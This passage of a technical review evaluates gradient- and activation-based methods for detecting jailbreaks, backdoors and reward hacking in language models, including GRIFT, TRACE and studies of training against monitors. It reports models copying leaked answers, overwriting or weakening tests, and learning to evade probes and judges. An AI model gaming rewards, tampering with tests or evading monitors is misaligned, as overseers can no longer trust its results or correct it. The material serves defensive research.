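| GradSafe | 62.9% | 3.23 s | 50.6 GB |
| Gradient Cuff | 7.7% | 39.76 s | 1.8 GB |
| Llama Guard, prompt only | 70.1% | 0.71 s | 22.2 GB |
| WildGuard, prompt only | 39.0% | 4.77 s | 22.7 GB |
| GuardReasoner, prompt only | 24.1% | 11.90 s | 15.3 GB |
| SelfGrader | 2.5% | 0.77 s | 0.6 GB |

GradSafe let through only 5 per cent of AutoDAN attacks but 99 per cent of ActorAttack attacks, which spread a request over several turns. It also needed more than the 48 gigabytes of memory on one of the chips used in the test. Its reference prompts and threshold were chosen for Llama-2, which may explain some of the failures. Gradient Cuff caught far more attacks, but it was the slowest method and wrongly flagged many prompts in several harmless sets. SelfGrader's developers ran the comparison, so its lead needs independent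 confirmation, but GradSafe's memory use and Gradient Cuff's slowness don't depend on that lead.

A classifier model can also be much faster than those in the table. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) presents one with 8 billion weights that takes about 25 milliseconds per input on an H100, in batches of 50. The hardware and batch sizes differ, so this time isn't directly comparable with those above.

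The SelfGrader comparison didn't include an activation probe. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested one in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* on a different task, deciding whether a described case breaks a written rule. Their detector uses the average difference in activations between compliant and violating examples, computed from as few as ten labelled pairs. Scoring a new case takes one forward pass and one dot product. On cases similar to its examples, the detector had an AUROC of 0.952, compared with 0.908 for the best classifier, though the classifiers had no examples from this domain. GradSafe also beat the deployed classifiers when its references were sixteen pairs of compliance examples, but with its original references it did no better than chance.

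The activation detector and a classifier based only on words both had an average AUROC of 0.728 on types of data missing from the detector's examples. Deleting the rule from the input also didn't make the detector less accurate, so it was probably recognising cases that sound like violations. It would need further testing before anyone used it to detect a hidden mechanism, but these comparisons don't show that a gradient check would do better on live requests.

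### Steering an answer with gradients

Gradients can also change an answer while the model is writing it. In *Beyond Linear Steering*, Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier to recognise tones and debating styles from a language model's activations. Their method, K-Steering, computes the gradient of the classifier's scores during generation and uses it to move the activations towards the wanted style. The backward pass goes only through the classifier.

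Steering takes little computation. The classifier has two hidden layers of 256 units. For a language model with 3.2 billion weights and activation vectors of 3,072 entries, one steering step takes about 3.4 million operations per token, or 0.05 per cent of the 6.4 billion that the model itself uses. Ten steps take 0.5 per cent. The steps must run one after another, so the delay could be larger than these percentages suggest. Oozeer and colleagues give formulas for the computation but do not report a measured delay per token.

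With one step at one layer, K-Steering raised the average probability of a target tone by 17 to 46 percentage points in three models, as measured by a separate classifier. Adding a fixed vector of average activation differences raised it by 11 to 24 points. When both methods acted on every layer, neither was clearly better. K-Steering's gradient shows how to change the output of its own classifier, which may rely on different features from those that determine the model's answer.

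Sharma and Trivedi use gradients from the language model itself but compute them in advance. They add up the parameter gradients of N examples of the desired behaviour to get G. For each new prompt, they run the model with its normal weights θ and with slightly changed weights θ + εG, where ε is one millionth. The steering change to an activation a is then

change = −(η / N) × (a(θ + εG) − a(θ)) / ε

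where η sets the strength. This approximates how one training step on the examples would change the activation. It takes two forward passes per prompt and enough memory for a gradient as large as the model. A server with 4-bit weights would probably round such small weight changes away.

On multiple-choice questions about refusing requests, this method raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's share of desired answers from 62 to 98 per cent. In open-ended writing, it raised the average refusal score only from 4.88 to 4.92 out of 10. For writing, Sharma and Trivedi steered only the first generated token, so later tokens shouldn't take longer. Their steered runs on paired examples took about 3.6 times as long as unsteered ones, but they don't report the delay per token.

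Drechsel and Herbold's averaged activation gradients are even simpler to use on a live service, because they require one vector addition per token at each steered layer and no backward pass while the model is answering.

### Checking only suspicious answers

An operator could run an activation check on every request and a gradient check only on requests that the activation check flags. None of these papers measures such a system, or any gradient check, at production scale, so the compute figures and error rates below are worked examples.

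Measured in forward passes over the prompt and answer, the average extra cost per request is

extra cost = a + 3f

where a is the cost of the activation check and f is the share of requests it flags. If the server can read the activations during generation, a is almost zero, because a dot product takes only thousands of operations. Flagging 5 per cent of requests then costs 0.15 forward passes per request, compared with 3 for checking everything. If the activation check needs its own forward pass, the total rises to 1.15.

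The gradient check can't catch a case that the activation check has missed. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 answers come from a hidden mechanism, and that the gradient check catches 90 per cent of the cases it receives and raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of normal answers. The table shows how the results depend on the activation check, assuming the two checks make unrelated errors.

| Requests flagged | Hidden cases among them | Extra forward passes per request | Hidden cases caught | False alarms |
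|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 0.03 | 45 | 19 |
| 5% | 80 | 0.15 | 72 | 98 |
| 20% | 90 | 0.60 | 81 | 398 |
| 100% | 100 | 3.00 | 90 | 1,998 |

When the activation check flags 5 per cent of requests, the system misses 28 cases. Twenty of those never reach the gradient check, so even a perfect gradient check would miss them. But the activation check also removes most of the false alarms, which matters if people have to review each one.

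Catching 80 per cent of hidden cases while flagging 5 per cent requires a good activation check. If the scores for normal and hidden cases follow normal distributions with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.98 means catching about 90 per cent of hidden cases at that setting, and 0.95 means catching 75 per cent. The best activation method without labels had an AUROC of 0.761 on Lyons Keenan and colleagues' context-dependent backdoor, which would mean catching only 26 per cent. After the gradient check, about 23 of 100 hidden cases would be caught. Gradients would be most useful for hidden mechanisms that leave normal-looking activations, but this design would rarely send those cases to the gradient check.

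The share of requests flagged can also change with the traffic. When Sadhu and colleagues reused one threshold across different domains, the false-positive rate at 95 per cent detection rose to between 77 and 94 per cent. If 80 per cent of requests were flagged, the gradient checks would use as much compute as 2.4 forward passes per request on average, instead of 0.15. An operator could cap the number of checks, but some flagged requests would then go unchecked.

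Sending a random 1 per cent of unflagged requests to the gradient check would help estimate how many cases the activation check misses. It would add about 0.03 forward passes per request on average. If the activation check misses 20 cases per 100,000 requests, this sample would find only one of them per 560,000 or so requests, along with roughly 100 false alarms.

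## What do gradients add during reinforcement learning?

During reinforcement learning, a developer can still keep a hidden mechanism from dominating the model's behavior by changing which responses the model learns from, whereas a model in a live service has already learned whatever mechanisms it has. Training also runs a backward pass at every step, so the training system already has the software and memory to compute gradients, which serving systems usually lack.

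### Rewards that check only the answer

Researchers call the kind of training used on the maths model reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because a program checks each final answer. GRPO, a common training algorithm, samples a group of responses to each problem, called rollouts, and compares them:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

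If two of eight rollouts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Leaving out some refinements, training then changes the weights in the direction of

average over rollouts of advantage × ∇_θ log p(response given prompt)

Every token in a rollout has the same advantage, so when the maths model writes sensible-looking algebra and then copies the leaked answer, training reinforces both. The reward does not depend on whether the reasoning produced the answer.

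Wang, Pham and colleagues point out that even without a leaked answer, a model can take a shortcut on multiple-choice questions by guessing, which can earn the reward whatever reasoning it writes first.

The gradient used for training can't show which rollouts took a shortcut, because it sums the gradients of all the rollouts, weighted by advantage. If all eight rollouts copy the leaked answer, they all earn the average reward, so their advantages are zero and they contribute nothing to the sum. A detector therefore needs a separate gradient for each rollout, computed from the loss on the rollout's text and not from its reward.

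This takes extra time, but much less than generating the rollouts. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for a model with 1.5 billion weights, each step took 320 seconds for generation and 36 seconds for the forward and backward passes. Repeating those passes would lengthen each step by about 10 per cent, if computing the gradients separately were as efficient as computing their sum.

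### Cutting the reasoning short

TRACE, the method that Wang, Joshi and colleagues developed for their maths model, looks for shortcuts without using gradients. It relies on the idea that copying an answer takes less reasoning than working it out:

1. Cut the model's reasoning off at several points.
2. At each point, make the model answer immediately, and record the average reward over several attempts.
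3. Plot this average against the share of the reasoning kept, and measure the area under the curve.
4. Flag the response if the area is larger than the average for the model before reinforcement learning.

Suppose the cuts are at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent. A copying model might earn 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, for an area of 0.85. A model that needs its reasoning might earn 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1, for an area of about 0.28.

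On maths, TRACE reached an F1 score near 1, while a text monitor levelled off near 0.7. On code, TRACE scored about 0.6. Neither method works if the model writes no reasoning, which happened with one small model trained on code. TRACE could also flag an honest response to a problem that the model can solve without written reasoning.

### Gradient fingerprints

Wang, Pham and colleagues' method, GRIFT, compares the parameter gradients of whole responses:

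1. Find the five layers that change the model's internal vectors most, by comparing each layer's output with that of the layer before.
2. Add LoRA adapters to the attention matrices in these layers. For each response, compute the gradient of its loss with respect to the adapter weights.
3. Compress the gradient to 1,024 numbers by random projection and scale it to length 1. This is the fingerprint.
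4. Divide the fingerprints into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each one to the nearer of two centres.
5. Inspect the 16 responses closest to each centre. The cluster with more honest responses among its 16 becomes the honest cluster, and the other becomes the hacking cluster.
6. Score every response by its squared distances to the two centres.

In the experiments, the language model GPT-5.3 did the inspection in place of a human expert. It had no information about the loophole. The score is

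score = exp(−d_hack) / (exp(−d_honest) + exp(−d_hack))

A response with a squared distance of 0.2 from the hacking centre and 0.9 from the honest centre scores 0.67. Swapping the distances gives 0.33. A high score therefore indicates hacking, although the paper's introduction describes the score as higher for honest responses.

The score depends only on the difference between the two distances. The fingerprint's length cancels in that difference, leaving the dot product of the fingerprint with the line joining the two centres, plus a constant. GRIFT is therefore a linear detector, like the averaged gradients that Drechsel and Herbold used to recognise concepts, but it replaces most of the labels with clustering.

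### How well the fingerprints detect hacking

Wang, Pham and colleagues tested GRIFT on Qwen models with 3 to 4 billion weights. The maths and code prompts contained leaked answers, and counterfactual prompts supplied the correct labels. The third task was multiple-choice logic questions. GPT-5 judged whether the reasoning supported the answer, so a "hack" on this task is a correct answer with faulty reasoning, which may or may not have been a guess. The table gives approximate F1 scores.

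| Task | GRIFT | TRACE | Text monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Code | 80% | 60% | 10% |
| Maths, early in training | 77% | At most 53% | At most 43% |

The text monitors were Qwen2.5 models with 32 or 72 billion weights, so a newer model might do better. GPT-5.3 also inspected examples for GRIFT, but not for TRACE or the monitors.

A comparison on the maths task controls for that help by clustering activations from the same five layers and labelling the clusters in the same way. This gave an F1 of 0.65 at step 5 and 0.66 at step 10, compared with 0.77 and 0.76 for GRIFT. Clustering embeddings of the text gave 0.58 at both steps. This is the most direct evidence that hacking is easier to detect from gradients than from activations when labels are scarce.

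The comparison with labelled activations is less convincing. A linear classifier trained on activations scored about 0.49, below the clusters that used no training labels. Activations can support much better detectors on other tasks. In *hacktrace* (2026), which covers reward hacking in code, supervised probes had AUROCs of about 0.99 when comparing responses to the same problem, and a logistic regression with 22 features reached 0.985. The tasks differ, but the low score in the GRIFT comparison is probably due more to the particular classifier than to a limitation of activations.

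GRIFT's F1 on maths fell to 0.16 at step 20, when 92 per cent of the responses were hacks. K-means tends to produce clusters of similar size, so it splits such an uneven set badly. Suppose 80 of 1,000 responses are honest, and the "honest" cluster contains 500 responses, including 50 of those 80. The F1 for this split is 0.17 if the aim is to find honest responses, but 0.66 if the aim is to find hacks.

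The reported 0.16 therefore suggests that the F1 scores measure how well GRIFT finds honest responses, though the paper's description of the metric doesn't specify this. If so, the high scores early in training are less impressive. The paper gives text statistics for 370 maths responses at step 5, of which 261 were honest. Labelling all 370 honest would give an F1 of 0.83, higher than GRIFT's 0.77.

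The contents of the clusters are better evidence. On code, 55 to 59 per cent of the responses in the honest cluster passed the counterfactual test, compared with 9 to 10 per cent in the hacking cluster. At the first two checkpoints on maths, the figures were 80 to 82 per cent and 34 to 36 per cent. The fingerprints clearly separate the two kinds of response, but over 40 per cent of the responses in the honest cluster on code were hacks. GPT-5.3 rated at least 94 per cent of the responses it inspected in that cluster as honest, but it still identified the better cluster every time.

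### What else could separate the clusters?

Kim and colleagues found that answer format can dominate gradients, but that is unlikely to be the explanation here because the responses within each task share a format. Hacks and honest responses also had similar numbers of characters, words and sentences, although those counts wouldn't reflect differences in layout or phrasing.

Problem difficulty is a more serious alternative explanation. The model is more likely to fail the counterfactual test on hard problems, so hacks should be more common there. Hard problems may also differ in topic, which affects the gradient. Comparing honest and copied responses to the same problem would help separate the effect of hacking from those of difficulty and topic. A real training run may also contain several kinds of hack. Even on the logic task, a third cluster appeared by step 25, and two centres couldn't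 represent all three.

Using five layers instead of all of them raised F1 on the logic task by 4 to 10 points and cut the running time from 10.2 to 2.8 minutes. Wang, Pham and colleagues describe these as times per sample, which seems too long for the amount of computation. A model with 4 billion weights needs about 150 trillion operations for a text of 6,000 tokens, which takes less than half a second on an Nvidia H100. If checking one rollout took 2.8 minutes, checking the 256 rollouts in a training step would take 12 hours.

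### Filtering the training data

GRIFT can also select responses for further training. Wang, Pham and colleagues stopped reinforcement learning before hacking had taken over and sampled new responses to the training problems. They kept the correct ones, removed those that GRIFT identified as hacks, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. The table gives accuracy on the real task, which for maths and code means passing the counterfactual test.

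| Training | Maths | Code | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, no intervention | 5.7% | 16.2% | 44.3% |
| Stopped early | 30.5% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
| Then fine-tuned on a random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% | 48.3% |
| Then fine-tuned on TRACE's selection | 35.0% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Then fine-tuned on GRIFT's selection | 37.1% | 23.3% | 53.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on clean data | 48.4% | 36.5% | Not applicable |

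On maths, most of the improvement over no intervention came from stopping early, which raised accuracy by 24.8 points. Fine-tuning on GRIFT's selection added another 6.6 points. A developer who didn't know about the leak might not know when to stop.

GRIFT beat TRACE by about 9 of 440 test questions on maths and about 7 of 230 on logic, gaps that chance could produce. The gap on code, about 21 of 271 questions, is harder to attribute to chance. GRIFT was also the only filter that improved on the early-stopped model on code. For maths, 88 per cent of GRIFT's selection passed the counterfactual test, compared with 71 per cent of TRACE's.

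### Avoiding steep rewards

Gradients can also discourage reward hacking without identifying any particular hack. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that hacks often depend on fragile details. For example, a language model acting as judge might accept a wrong answer because of odd formatting, but reject it when the formatting changes slightly. The reward then falls sharply when the weights of the model being trained change a little.

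Their method, gradient regularisation, penalises steep slopes by maximising

average reward − γ × ‖gradient of the average reward‖²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. Training on this penalty requires the Hessian multiplied by the gradient, which the method estimates from two gradients. If L is the negative of the average reward, then

H∇L ≈ (∇L(θ + ε∇L) − ∇L(θ)) / ε

Both gradients use the same rollouts, so they require no extra generation. In one set of experiments, the policy update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, but generation took 7.4 seconds, so the total time rose by about 1 per cent.

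Ackermann and colleagues compared this with the usual safeguard, a KL penalty, which keeps the model's output probabilities close to those of the original. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The judge, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights, had access to the correct answer.

| Reward and size of trained model | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
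|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule-based, 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge, 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge, 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, models learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5 per cent before training to 1.9 per cent. In a run with the smaller model, the length of the gradient increased as the hacking began. Such an increase could serve as a warning that a run contains hacking, but it doesn't show which rollouts are hacks.

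The theory behind the method assumes that similar answers should get similar rewards. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold in maths, where changing one digit can make an answer wrong. They also warn that the method could favour a hack that earns a steady reward over a wide range of weights. Copying a leaked answer may be such a hack, because it earns the reward however the model words its reasoning. Gradient regularisation might therefore not help the maths model much.

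### Choosing what to learn from

A third use of gradients is to compute influence scores, which help select the rollouts or problems that should help the model most. In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied PPO, an algorithm related to GRPO. After each round of data collection, they score each record (a single action or a whole response) by the dot product of the gradients of its training objective and the estimated return, which is the total reward. They remove some or all of the records with negative scores, then train on the rest. In a simple navigation game, the worst records were mostly ones where the algorithm had misjudged an action, such as by giving credit for a bad move.

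In games and simulated control tasks, this filtering matched standard training in 20 to 67 per cent fewer rounds. When Hu, Wu and colleagues trained a language model with 2.7 billion weights to be less toxic, the filtering removed about half the data and cut the total running time by about three quarters.

But this score favors hacking if the reward can be hacked. A copied answer earns the full reward, so a gradient step that encourages copying raises the estimated return, and the filter would tend to keep that step.

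The scores also estimate a record's effect only one round ahead. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) found records in a lunar-landing game that seemed harmful in the short term but helped in the end. Their method tracks a record's effect through later training. Each later step of size η multiplies the change the record made to the weights by I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix and H is the Hessian of that step's loss. With η at 0.1, a change in a direction of curvature 2 shrinks to 11 per cent of its size after ten steps, while a change in a flat direction persists.

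On two simulated robots, predictions from the one-round score had rank correlations of 0.06 and 0.14 with the effects of removing data and retraining. Following the effects over two rounds raised the correlations to 0.19 and 0.22, which is still low, even on small control tasks. Ignoring how a record changes the data the model collects later made almost no difference.

Other methods select problems instead of rollouts, using a separate validation set. Zhu and colleagues' method, CROPI, scores each training problem by how similar its gradient is to those of up to 100 validation questions, much as LESS does. It rescores the problems at each phase and trains on the top 10 per cent. To save time, it reuses rollouts that the model generated before training.

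On the model with 1.5 billion weights, training on all the data took 2.66 times as many steps as CROPI. CROPI's final accuracy on the targeted benchmarks was only slightly higher, at 70.3 per cent compared with 69.4. The validation questions came from the benchmarks' own test sets, which favours CROPI on those benchmarks, but its accuracy also improved on others.

*GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses new rollouts from the current model, because old ones can miss behaviours that emerge during training, as reward hacking often does. Its validation set consists of trusted problems. The method did better than selection by accuracy when some of the rewards were unreliable, but random errors in the reward are different from a loophole that works every time.

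| Method | Gain | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering records by influence | About 4 times faster in the toxicity test | Small |
| CROPI | 2.17 times faster to reach 70% accuracy | 1.2 hours of selection per 5.2 hours of training |
| GradAlign | Higher accuracy than other selection methods | About 65% of training, by Yang and colleagues' estimate |

The settings Yang and colleagues list work out to about 52 per cent, but using 128 rollouts per validation problem instead of 16 would give their figure.

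For the maths model, a trusted set would contain problems without a leaked ID. The gradients of problems that teach copying should align less well with the gradients of this set. *LearnAlign* (2025) instead compares each problem with the rest of the training data, which could favour problems that teach copying if most of that data has the leak. Selecting problems may not require gradients. *CircuitLens* (Chen, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) scored problems by the activity of 46 attention heads in a single forward pass. Training on the lowest-scoring problems beat training on randomly selected ones by 1.6 to 2.9 points on three maths benchmarks.

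### Training against a detector

A detector that works on a finished model may stop working once training depends on its output. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems where it could earn the reward by overwriting the tests. They lowered the reward whenever an activation probe or a language-model judge flagged a response, but the model still learned to hack in most runs.

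With the probe, the model first learned hacks that the probe already missed. Later, its activations shifted so that the probe gave lower scores to the same text. Training never used the probe's gradient, so the penalty alone was enough to cause this shift. With the judge, the model justified its hacks more, and the share with an explanation after the code rose from 5 per cent in unmonitored runs to 29 per cent. In a smaller comparison, accuracy fell by 43 per cent for the judge used in training and by 30 to 34 per cent for three judges that were not.

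The detectors' accuracy before training predicted these results poorly. Wong and colleagues simulated detectors that were right 70 or 90 per cent of the time and made their errors at random. These did at least as well as real detectors of similar or higher accuracy, because random errors have no pattern for the model to learn.

Removing flagged rollouts instead of penalising them prevented the shift in activations. A penalty makes unflagged responses score better than flagged ones, so training favours anything that avoids a flag. Removal takes away that comparison, but hacks the detector misses still earn full reward. Some runs with the probe therefore still learned to hack, and removal brought no benefit with the judge.

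GRIFT's filter also works by removal, but Wang, Pham and colleagues applied it only once, after reinforcement learning had stopped. Their results don't show how it would perform at every training step. On code, the hacks left in the honest cluster would keep earning rewards and could become more common. If GRIFT's score became a penalty, the model might also learn to change its gradients, because parameter gradients depend on activations, which a penalty can shift.

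In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) avoid rewarding evasion by controlling which parameters each rollout updates, leaving the reward unchanged. They add two adapters to the model. Unflagged rollouts update both, while flagged rollouts update only the second, which the developer deletes after training. The model also trains on a related task without loopholes, using only the first adapter.

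They tested this with Qwen3-8B on number puzzles where the model could cheat by replacing or weakening the test that checked its answer. The monitor could detect only replacement. With a penalty, the model stopped replacing the test but learned to weaken it in about 26 per cent of responses. With routing, hacks of all kinds fell to nearly zero once the second adapter was removed, and the share of puzzles the model solved was about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

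The monitor in that experiment was a programmed rule. A gradient fingerprint could supply the flags instead, but its clusters would have to stay accurate as the model changed, even after most rollouts had become hacks.
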